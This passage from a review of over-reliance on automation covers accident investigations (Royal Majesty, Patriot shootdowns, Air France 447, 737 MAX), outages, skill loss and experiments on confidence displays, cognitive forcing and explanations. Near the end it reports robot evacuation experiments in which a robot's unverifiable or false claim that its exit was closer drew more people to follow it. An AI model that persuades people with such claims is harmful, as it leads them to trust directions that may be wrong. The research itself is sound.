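*Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection in Population-Based Mammography Screening*, a study of Germany's screening programme by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), comes closer to recording reliance itself. It followed more than 460,000 women. Radiologists found 17.6% more cancers when they used the AI, without recalling more women for further tests. Because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, the researchers had to adjust for differences between examinations read with and without it. The estimate will be off if those examinations also differed in ways the adjustment missed.

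The German system showed a warning only after a radiologist had judged an image normal and the AI had rated it highly suspicious. The warning appeared in about 4,000 examinations. Radiologists changed their assessment in about 1,100 of them, which led to around 200 cancer diagnoses. They dismissed the other 2,900 or so warnings, or nearly three in four.

On these figures, as few as one in twenty warnings could have been correct, so radiologists may have been right to dismiss most of them. But doing so may also have delayed some women's diagnoses. A woman whose radiologist wrongly dismissed the warning would have received a normal result, and her cancer would have been found only when she developed symptoms or returned for her next screening two years later.

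## Accidents, outages and loss of skill

When an automated system fails in use, three problems can look like over-reliance. People may follow the system despite evidence against it, the display may hide the failure, or people may recognise the failure but be unable to override the system. Teaching people to trust the system less helps only when they have evidence that it is wrong and can act on that evidence.

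### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The passenger ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard and ran aground on the way. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the fullest account of the accident.

About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark. For about 34 hours the autopilot steered by these estimates while the wind pushed the ship off its route.

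The receiver signalled the change with a one-second series of chirps and the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on its screen, which was in the chart room behind the officers' console. The installer had not connected an external alarm. The map on the console looked the same as before and showed the ship on course.

The officers also relied on an alarm that could not work in this situation. It sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's dead-reckoning position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and compass data, the two positions agreed however far the ship drifted. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS.

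A second receiver, Loran-C, used radio signals from land and showed the correct position at the grounding site. The ship drifted 17 miles in about 34 hours, or about half a mile an hour. The two receivers normally agreed to within about a mile, so comparing them would have shown an unusual gap within a few hours. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 5 and 6 p.m. on the last day and found them a mile apart, but if the ship drifted steadily, it was already about 14 miles off course by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

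As the ship approached land, the officers had several more chances to notice:

| Time on 10 June | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6:45 to 7:20 p.m. | A radar target appeared where the chief officer expected the buoy at the entrance to Boston's shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. | Glare kept him from seeing it, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy. |
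| About 8:30 p.m. | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then high red lights, which were on Nantucket Island. | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. |
| By 9:45 p.m. | The next buoy had not appeared. | The second officer told the captain he had seen it. |
| Shortly after 10:10 p.m. | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead. | The second officer did nothing. |
| 10:20 p.m. | The ship veered sharply. | He began steering by hand, and the ship ran aground five minutes later. |

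A depth alarm might have given up to 40 minutes' warning, but the crew had left it at its harbour setting of zero instead of the usual three metres.

For most of the voyage, the display hid the failure. In the last two hours, the second officer had evidence from outside the machine but kept following the map. He said he had reported the missing buoy as seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The NTSB named this over-reliance as a cause of the accident, along with poor training, deficient equipment design and the second officer's failure to act.

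### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They hit a British Tornado in March, killing its crew of two, and an American F/A-18C on 2 April, killing its pilot (FlightGlobal, 2004).

The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado carried equipment that should have identified it as friendly. In a report summarised by FlightGlobal, the British defence ministry suspected that this equipment had lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working. The ministry also blamed the Patriot system's classification criteria, the rules for opening fire and the operators' training.

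The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned in training to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, which leaves little time to deliberate. But in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

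The operators lacked a reliable sign that a target was friendly. According to the Defense Science Board, the identification system performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. Links to other radars and command posts were also too weak for the operators to reliably check an identification.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts the share of engagements that hit friendly forces at 18%. That matches two of 11, if the total consists of the nine missiles and two aircraft. The same two errors amount to about one in every 20,000 coalition flights. The first figure is so much higher because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, as in the earlier example of a detector for rare events.

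Neither figure shows how often operators should have overridden the system, because neither includes the times it classified a friendly aircraft as a missile and the operators held their fire. If the software was right nine times out of 11 and operators had no better information, following it could have been their best option. CNAS (2017), an American security think tank, cites the shootdowns as a lesson about highly automated weapons. The shootdowns are better evidence of poor identification and a procedure that discouraged doubt than of operators ignoring information they had.

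### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The sequence below comes from the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French aviation accident investigation agency. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

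| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Ice probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without protection against a stall. |
| 2:10:10 to 2:10:13 | The stall warning sounded twice, briefly. |
| 2:10:26 | Guidance bars on the pilots' displays reappeared and indicated a climb of 6,000 feet a minute. |
| 2:10:46 | By now the captain's and co-pilot's airspeed readings were valid again. |
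| 2:10:51 | The stall warning sounded again as the aircraft climbed through about 37,500 feet. |
| About 2:11:35 | The captain returned from his rest break. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hit the sea, still stalled. |

The two co-pilots noticed that they had lost their airspeed readings but did not connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The computers had rejected the readings but did not display a message about this. Instead, the screen showed quickly changing messages that listed the consequences, such as the autopilot disconnecting.

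The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. BEA simulated the flight without his inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left but stayed near its altitude. BEA suggests that he feared flying too fast and probably followed the guidance bars. The bars cannot explain how the climb began, because the aircraft was already rising at 6,000 feet a minute before they indicated that rate, but he may have kept climbing partly because of them.

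The stall warning was also misleading. When the measured speed fell very low, the system treated its angle readings as invalid and silenced the warning. Lowering the nose, which was the correct response, could make the readings valid and set off the warning again. At least twice, the pilot then pulled the nose back up and the warning stopped.

If BEA is right about the guidance bars, the crew relied too much on them and too little on the stall warning, since they did not act on it even though it was correct. Telling the crew to trust the automation less would not have solved this, because they needed to know which parts of it still worked.

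### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with MCAS, a program that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wing seemed to be at too steep an angle to the air. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that a replacement angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook, falsely warning of a stall, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, then repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who countered it less strongly and lost control.

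The crew did not know that MCAS was counteracting their inputs, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. The alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on their aircraft, because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display.

Before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, Boeing had told airlines to use two switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report (2019) shows that the crew used them. This stopped MCAS, the automated system pushing the nose down, but the pilots then had to move the tail with a hand wheel, and the force of the air was too strong for them. Power to the motor later came back on, probably because the crew wanted to use it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

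The Ethiopian crew had left the engines at take-off power, and the high speed made the wheel harder to turn. American and French investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report (2022) included too little about how the crew flew the aircraft. But both crews fought the automated system, so they did not trust it too much. The Lion Air crew lacked information about what was moving the tail and why, and the override on the Ethiopian flight was too hard to use. Boeing's reliance on a single sensor and on pilots responding correctly within seconds mattered most.

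### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigators study failures that ended badly. If automation fails 1,000 times and crews catch 990 of the failures, the other ten could lead to ten accident reports, each describing a crew that did not catch the failure. Someone who read only those reports could not tell whether crews catch 99% of failures or none.

In a rare partial count of one kind of failure, BEA studied 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time, and in one case the readings were continuously invalid for three minutes and 20 seconds. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits of speed and angle.

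Counting Air France 447, 13 of 14 crews kept control. The true success rate is unknown, because BEA left out several known events for lack of data and crews may never have reported others. There was no sign that any of the 13 applied the official procedure either, and four did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. Most held a cruising attitude or descended. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights, and pilots in similar events often thought it was wrong. The Air France crew shared those doubts, but unlike most crews they climbed steeply.

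The Lion Air aircraft had the same sensor fault on its previous flight, with a different crew and an extra pilot in the cockpit. The pilots used switches to cut power to the tail motor and flew on to Jakarta. Their written report mentioned neither the switches nor the shaking control column, so the next crew did not learn what had worked. Safe recoveries can go unrecorded even when the information would save lives.

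### When the systems go down

Outages are closer to experiments than accidents are, because their timing usually has little to do with how people were working. Researchers can compare the same organisation before, during and after an outage to see how well people manage without the system. They can't tell from this whether people followed the system when it was wrong.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, cancelled non-urgent operations and appointments but kept its emergency departments open. In England, many family doctors lost access to their record system, and the health service told practices to use paper records and handwritten prescriptions.

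*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) used internet scans to look for disruptions at 2,232 American hospitals and found them at 759 (34%). The researchers classed 239 of the 1,098 affected services as directly involved in patient care. The scans could not show whether patients were harmed or what staff did during the disruptions. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not checked whether the affected networks used its software.

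After a faulty CrowdStrike software update in July 2024, Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It put the cost at $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in extra expenses. Its pilots could still fly and its aircraft still worked, but its crew-tracking program could not keep up with the number of changes. Other large American airlines recovered sooner, so the cost depended on each company's systems and backups as well as the update.

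On 19 September 2025, a ransomware attack disabled check-in and boarding software that Collins Aerospace supplied to several European airports. Staff in Brussels checked passengers in by hand, but the airport expected to manage only about half its schedule this way and asked airlines to cancel nearly 140 of the following Monday's 276 departures. At Heathrow, most flights still operated, partly because some airlines had a working backup.

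Hospital record systems go down often enough for researchers to study many outages together. For *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (2018), Larsen, Fong and colleagues searched about 80,000 safety reports from an American hospital group and found 76 that concerned downtime. Nearly half involved laboratory orders or results. In 46% of the 76 reports, staff had no downtime procedure or did not follow the one they had. Like accident reports, safety reports underrepresent the outages that staff handled well, because staff rarely file one when the paper forms work.

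Harrison and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by comparing surgical patients whose operations overlapped a record-system outage with similar patients whose operations did not. The outage group had slightly longer operations and hospital stays, but there was no clear difference in deaths within 30 days. Most of these outages were short, and a surgeon can continue an operation without the record system.

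Longer outages appear to be more dangerous. *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, found that American hospitals hit by ransomware treated about a fifth fewer patients in the first week. Among older patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from roughly three in 100 to four in 100. An attack can disable monitors, laboratory systems and communications at once, so the increase does not measure dependence on any one of them.

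### Whether skills fade

People can take over from a failed machine only if they still have the skills. As Bainbridge predicted, automation may remove the practice that maintains those skills.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though many rarely practised. They had more trouble with reasoning tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising an instrument failure.

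This suggests that practising only hand-flying would miss the more vulnerable skills. However, the researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots, so the reasoning tasks may always have been harder for them. The pilots also knew they were being watched, which may have kept them more attentive than they would be on a long night flight.

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested the hand-flying of 126 airline pilots and found more evidence of decline. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew a manual approach less precisely than short-haul pilots. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the sample was much larger than Casner's, and the results suggest that manual skill declines when pilots get very little practice.

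Lost skill is a less convincing explanation for Air France 447, because the crew may never have acquired the skill they needed. BEA found that the co-pilots had practised for stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. Airline pilots also had no experience of flying by hand at high altitude.

The most discussed evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and the share of patients in whom they find at least one is a standard measure of quality. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those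 done without AI in the three months after.

| Colonoscopies | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

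The results call for caution because the study compared different patients at different times and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The last row of the table shows that even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before they started using it. That gap could be due to chance, a change in the patients or a heavier workload. Either of the last two would also have lowered the unaided rate.

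Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to highlight something, and so looked less carefully when it was off. A reminder or a few weeks of unaided work might reverse that habit, but the study did not follow the doctors long enough to find out.

Sánchez, who searched the medical literature up to August 2026, bases the case for lost diagnostic skill on this one study and treats before-and-after comparisons like it as a source of hypotheses. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have them all work without it.

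Even if the fall is real, AI could be worth using. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, AI raised the detection rate by 8.8 and 14.4 percentage points. If doctors gain 8.8 points over their old rate when they have AI and lose 6 points when they don't, the average rate rises as long as AI is available in more than about 41% of colonoscopies (6 ÷ 14.8). With a gain of 14.4 points, the threshold is about 29%. This calculation may overstate the benefit of AI, because the Polish centres did not see gains like these and the extra detections in the trial with the larger gain were mostly of small adenomas.

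### Partial and complete dependence

Dependence is partial if people can still do a task without the machine, but more slowly, less well or on a smaller scale. It is complete if they cannot do it to a usable standard.

Nearly all the evidence on skill and outages suggests that people depend on technology only partly. Even if the fall is taken at face value, the Polish doctors kept about four fifths of their earlier detection rate. During outages, hospitals continued to treat emergencies using paper records. None of these studies found a group of trained people who had lost a skill entirely.

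People depend completely on a machine when it does something they could not do at the required speed, scale or force. Delta's staff could not reassign thousands of crew members by hand in time to save the schedule, and the Ethiopian pilots could not turn the wheel. Practice would have made little difference, because these limits came from how the companies had designed the work or the aircraft.

The studies may understate future dependence because they tested people who had learned their jobs before the machine arrived, or had at least practised without it. The Polish doctors had done thousands of colonoscopies before they used AI. A doctor who trains with AI from the first day may never develop unaided skill, and a before-and-after study could not detect the problem because there would be no earlier unaided performance to compare.

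## Experiments on designs meant to reduce over-reliance

A designer can easily make people more suspicious of a machine, for instance by putting a warning on every answer. But suspicious people also reject more correct advice, so a design improves accuracy only if it prevents more mistakes than it causes. Few experiments report both the mistakes prevented and the mistakes caused.

### Language models that express doubt

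A few words of doubt before an answer can act as an override cue. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. In two groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers expressed doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). Participants could also look things up elsewhere.

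People who saw the system express doubt in the first person agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw no doubt. An exploratory analysis suggests that they did better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Doubt expressed in general wording had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

The doubt appeared at random, so it did not indicate which answers were wrong. It probably helped by making people consult other sources or think harder.

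First-person expressions of doubt raised accuracy in this experiment, but the system was wrong half the time, which made accuracy easier to raise. Suppose doubt leads people to reject 20 more of every 100 wrong answers and 5 more of every 100 right ones. If the system is wrong half the time, people gain 10 correct answers per 100 questions and lose 2.5. If it is right 90% of the time, they gain 2 and lose 4.5.

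A system that expressed doubt selectively could avoid that loss. Suppose it answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and expresses doubt about 20 answers, including eight of the ten wrong ones. If people react to doubt as before, they would gain 1.6 correct answers and lose 0.6. Kim and colleagues cite research that found earlier language models were often overconfident and their expressions of doubt were a poor guide to their errors.

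The wording of an answer also affects how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% when it began with "I'm pretty confident it's". A programmer might treat the last two phrases as interchangeable. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the figures are rough.

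A phrase that cuts reliance to 4% makes people discard nearly every answer it introduces, including the correct ones. This does little harm if they can easily look up the answer, but people with no other source lose whatever help the system could have given.

### Confidence displays

Instead of putting doubt into words, a system can display a number or a colour. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three such displays in an experiment much like Kim's. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, with answers that GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, had written in advance. Four of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others saw one of these displays:

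- a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer
- a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and supporting or opposing arguments, each with its own uncertainty
- the text itself, with words shaded a darker red the less probable the model had rated them.

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the model more often. The bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers but did not increase agreement. People who saw the diagram also ran fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided.

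The diagram may have reduced checking because examining it felt like checking. People could compare the uncertainty of different arguments without leaving the page, but all of those figures came from the model whose answer was in question. The shaded words may have misled people because marking a few words in red can make the rest look verified. A language model can also assign a word a low probability because several synonyms would fit, which has nothing to do with whether the claim is true.

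The three displays differed in how finely they divided the answer, but also in format and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the experiment cannot show that the level of detail caused the differences in results. With about 48 people in each group, it could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, a display shows no sign of passing the h and f test if it increases agreement when half the answers are wrong and does not make people more accurate.

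Confidence displays have worked better in other experiments, two of which Kim and colleagues cite. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged the sentiment of texts and answered questions better when they saw the system's confidence as a number. In the other, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, a graph of the possible values made people slow down and think analytically when valuing houses. The system in both experiments gave a single output, so its uncertainty was easier to interpret than that of a paragraph containing several claims.

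### Graded alarms and fault signals

An alarm can also show how sure it is. The detector in the earlier example sounded 590 times in 10,000 cases, and 95 of those alarms were real. Suppose it had two sounds, an urgent one for strong evidence and a quieter one for weak evidence, and that they divided the alarms as follows:

| Alarm | Real | False | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 80 | 99 | 45% |
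| Quiet | 15 | 396 | 4% |
| Both together | 95 | 495 | 16% |

Someone could respond at once to the urgent alarm and check before responding to the quiet one. The detector is no more accurate than before, but people can now tell which alarms rest on better evidence. They may learn to ignore the quiet alarm, and would then miss 15 of the 95 real events. A trial of a graded alarm therefore has to count missed events at each level, because a faster response to urgent alarms could mask a worse response to the others.

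A fault signal shows the state of the machine rather than its confidence in one answer. On the *Royal Majesty*, a prominent, lasting signal would have helped the crew more than the brief chirps did. It would have appeared only when something was wrong, so the crew would have had little reason to reject correct positions.

That advantage exists only for faults the machine can detect. A guide robot can report a dead motor, but not an undetected map error, such as an exit marked where there is now a locked door. People may also take the absence of a fault signal as proof that the system is working correctly, and so make more omission errors when an undetected fault occurs.

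### Cues that show how to take over

A takeover cue shows people which control to use, what that control does and how long they have to act. It can help people who have already recognised an error to override the machine successfully, but it does not help them recognise errors, so it cannot improve their judgement of when to override.

A cue that an automated system might be wrong solves a different problem from a cue that shows how to disable it. The Lion Air crew were already counteracting the system, so a warning that it might be wrong would have added little, but a display identifying MCAS and the switches that cut power to the tail motor could have helped. The Ethiopian crew already knew about the switches and needed an override that took less force.

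Experiments on confidence displays cannot show how well takeover cues work, because participants in them override the system just by giving a different answer. To test a takeover cue, researchers need a task in which taking control is difficult or slow. They should record when people notice the fault separately from when they regain control, since a cue could help people regain control faster without affecting how soon they notice the fault. They also need trials in which the machine is working properly, to find out whether easier takeover leads people to interfere when they should not.

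### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrates, then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and estimated how much each would change the carbohydrates and flavour. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of cases.

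The researchers tried three kinds of forcing. Some participants had to answer before they saw the suggestion and could then revise their answer, some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups either had no AI or saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of the AI's confidence when it was low.

The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove. The study does not report separate results for correct suggestions, but the second row can be calculated from the first and third because each set of 12 scored questions had nine correct suggestions and three wrong ones.

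| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it at once answered 8% of the questions correctly, compared with 27% in the forcing groups. Both did much worse than people without AI, who answered 49% of these questions correctly. That 49% is roughly the share of errors people could have caught, so those who saw the suggestion at once caught at most about 16% of the catchable errors (8 ÷ 49), and those in the forcing groups caught at most about 55% (27 ÷ 49).

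Forcing lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. This offset most of the 19-point gain when the AI was wrong, because correct suggestions were three times as common. Over 12 questions, forcing added an average of 0.57 correct answers and lost 0.45, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, the overall score was slightly lower with forcing (33% against 35%), but this difference was not significant either.

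On these figures, cognitive forcing gains about as many right answers as it loses under the h and f test. It would do worse with a more accurate AI if people reacted in the same way. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, it would gain 1.9 right answers per 100 questions and lose about 4.5. It would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong suggestion did at least 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

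Under-reliance was also a serious problem in this experiment. Someone who always removed the ingredient that the AI suggested would have been right 75% of the time, compared with 56% or 57% for the people who used the AI. The correct suggestions that people did not use outnumbered the wrong ones they followed, so a designer who measured only over-reliance would have missed the more common error.

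The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no clear reason to choose the 30-second wait over the quicker button. The confidence note made no significant difference either.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort, and concluded that forcing helped high scorers more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers. The second increase was not statistically significant. But the two groups made similar gains in choosing the ingredient to remove, at 21 and 17 percentage points, and both gains were significant. The evidence for unequal benefits therefore comes mainly from the harder version of the task, where few people in either group succeeded.

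People found the forcing designs more complex, rating their complexity 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64 for the simpler displays. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on how much they would like to use the system, but neither difference was significant. They did not find the task harder. Participants who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose between designs by asking users which they preferred could therefore end up with one that encourages over-reliance.

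### When explanations help and when they persuade

In the meal experiment, every suggestion came with an explanation, yet people who saw the suggestion immediately caught few of the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people often treat an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of examining its content. The experiment had no group that received suggestions without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations reduced or increased over-reliance.

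*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests that results differ between studies because people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the reward. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the pay all affected how much they over-relied on the AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone.

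An explanation that is easier to check than the problem is to solve could in principle pass the h and f test with any machine. For example, someone who can trace a suggested route through a maze can see whether it works, so they can reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. If checking the explanation is as hard as solving the problem, the explanation offers no such benefit.

People cannot check some explanations in the time available. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 240 online workers to see one of four messages from a robot. The study used the simulated office described earlier. The robot had already made a mistake, and the crowd ran the other way.

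| Reason the robot gave for following it | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message (from the earlier study) | 12% |
| No reason, only a request to follow | 22% |
| It was a robot | 25% |
| It was an emergency robot | 32% |
| It knew the closest exit | 44% |

The two exits were equally far away, so the claim about the closest exit gave people no reason to prefer the robot's direction. Although the percentages rise steadily, only the last two messages had a statistically significant effect compared with no message. The rise from 12% to 25% with an empty reason, that the robot was a robot, could be chance. Comparisons with no message are also weaker than the others because the participants who got no message came from an earlier experiment, though it used the same simulation. The best evidence is the significant difference between a bare request (22%) and the claim about the exit (44%),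 which came from a single randomised experiment.

A second experiment compared a short version of the claim with a long one, in which the robot also said it knew where the emergency was and could use its camera to find an unblocked exit. The long version did not persuade more people (39%, against 42% for the short one), and people given it took about seven seconds longer to get out.

This was not strictly over-reliance, because the robot's exit was as good as the other one. But people could not verify the robot's claim before choosing, and a robot with a faulty map could display the same message, which would have drawn them towards a bad exit just as effectively. This kind of explanation increases reliance on both good and bad directions, so it makes over-reliance worse.

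### Warnings and practice with failures

Simply telling people to check often fails. Lyell and colleagues told their medical students to always check the drug reference, and the students still obeyed 64% of the false alerts. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) report in *Check the box!* that in Skitka's follow-up study, people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify did better than those who only received prompts to verify. Learning how the mistake happens may help people recognise when they are about to make it.

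Kupfer and colleagues tested a warning with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who acted as recruiters and chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two and underrated one. Participants could discover these errors only by opening more detailed pages about the applicants. One group read a warning that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information.

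The warning increased some kinds of checking. For the first job, people who had read it opened an average of 15 of the most detailed assessment pages, compared with eight in the control group. They rated their own decisions more highly than the control group did, but they did not choose significantly better applicants. On average, they picked 4.39 of the right five for each job, while the control group picked 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second.

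The task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit, since every group chose an average of more than four of the five right applicants. People who checked more chose better applicants, but this may be because careful people both check more and judge better. The correlation therefore does not show that making people check will improve their decisions.

Showing separate ratings for education, abilities and personality on the dashboard, instead of a single score for each applicant, made no significant difference to people's choices either. The extra detail came from the same faulty assessment, so it may have done little to help people find the errors.

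Experiencing real failures should convince people more than a written warning. Kupfer and colleagues describe process-control experiments in which people who saw the system make errors during training relied on it less afterwards. They also suggest planting errors in systems in use, then pointing out the ones that people miss. This would give people regular practice at catching errors, but the organisation would have to make sure that no planted error affected a real applicant or patient.

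One reason to repeat the practice is that a long run of good results can make people less cautious. In *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021), 110 people imagined leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. Each day they chose between an enjoyable trip and a dull drive to a village from which they could check on the cat. As the robot kept working, they trusted it more and checked less. In the fourth week, it failed on three consecutive days. A demonstration of the robot's skill and reports from other users had little or only temporary influence compared with people's own experience.

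Checking less often after many successes is reasonable up to a point, but people may stop checking long before their experience justifies it. Even 21 successful days in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 13% a day, because a system with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of such a run (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) found that participants in a virtual-reality experiment judged a robot's reliability before they had enough evidence to be confident.

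The same haste could make failure training backfire, because someone who sees three errors in a short session may conclude that a very reliable machine is unreliable and start rejecting good advice. Trainers can plant errors more often than the machine would make them, but they also need to tell trainees the true error rate and include enough correct advice to test whether trainees still accept it.

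### Accountability and a second person

People may check less when they feel that responsibility lies partly with the machine. Kupfer and colleagues describe an earlier flight-simulator experiment in which people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the system more and made better decisions.

Kupfer's own experiment did not repeat this success. One group of would-be recruiters read that European data-protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. They reported feeling more responsible than the control group, but they did not check significantly more or choose better applicants.

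Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability works when people must justify how they decided, but not when they are responsible only for the result. That does not fit their own experiment very well, because they had told participants to expect questions about their reasoning. They also suggest, more plausibly, that an extra notice adds little because people in experiments already expect the researchers to evaluate them. Accountability might matter more in an office where nobody normally reviews decisions, but employees might then protect themselves by recording more checks instead of thinking harder.

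In Skitka's experiment, pairs missed as many events as people working alone. If two people each missed 40% of a machine's errors independently, both would miss the same error only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The pairs' mistakes were evidently not independent, perhaps because both people were waiting for the same aid to alert them or each expected the other to check. Having the second person work without seeing the machine's output would remove the first cause, but the work would have to be done twice.

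### Apologies and promises

Some designs aim to win back trust after a machine makes a mistake. In Robinette, Howard and Wagner's *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, a robot led online participants through a virtual office to a meeting room. A fire alarm then sounded, and the robot pointed to an unmarked exit while a sign pointed to a different exit about as far away. The analysis included 319 people.

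In the emergency, 71% of participants followed the robot if it had taken a direct route to the meeting room, compared with 24% if it had taken a roundabout route. The researchers then tested whether a message could get more people to follow the robot after it had made this mistake. An apology or a promise to do better made no significant difference if it appeared immediately after the mistake. Either one significantly increased following if it appeared during the emergency, as people were deciding where to go. So did a false message that the robot's exit was closer. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect.

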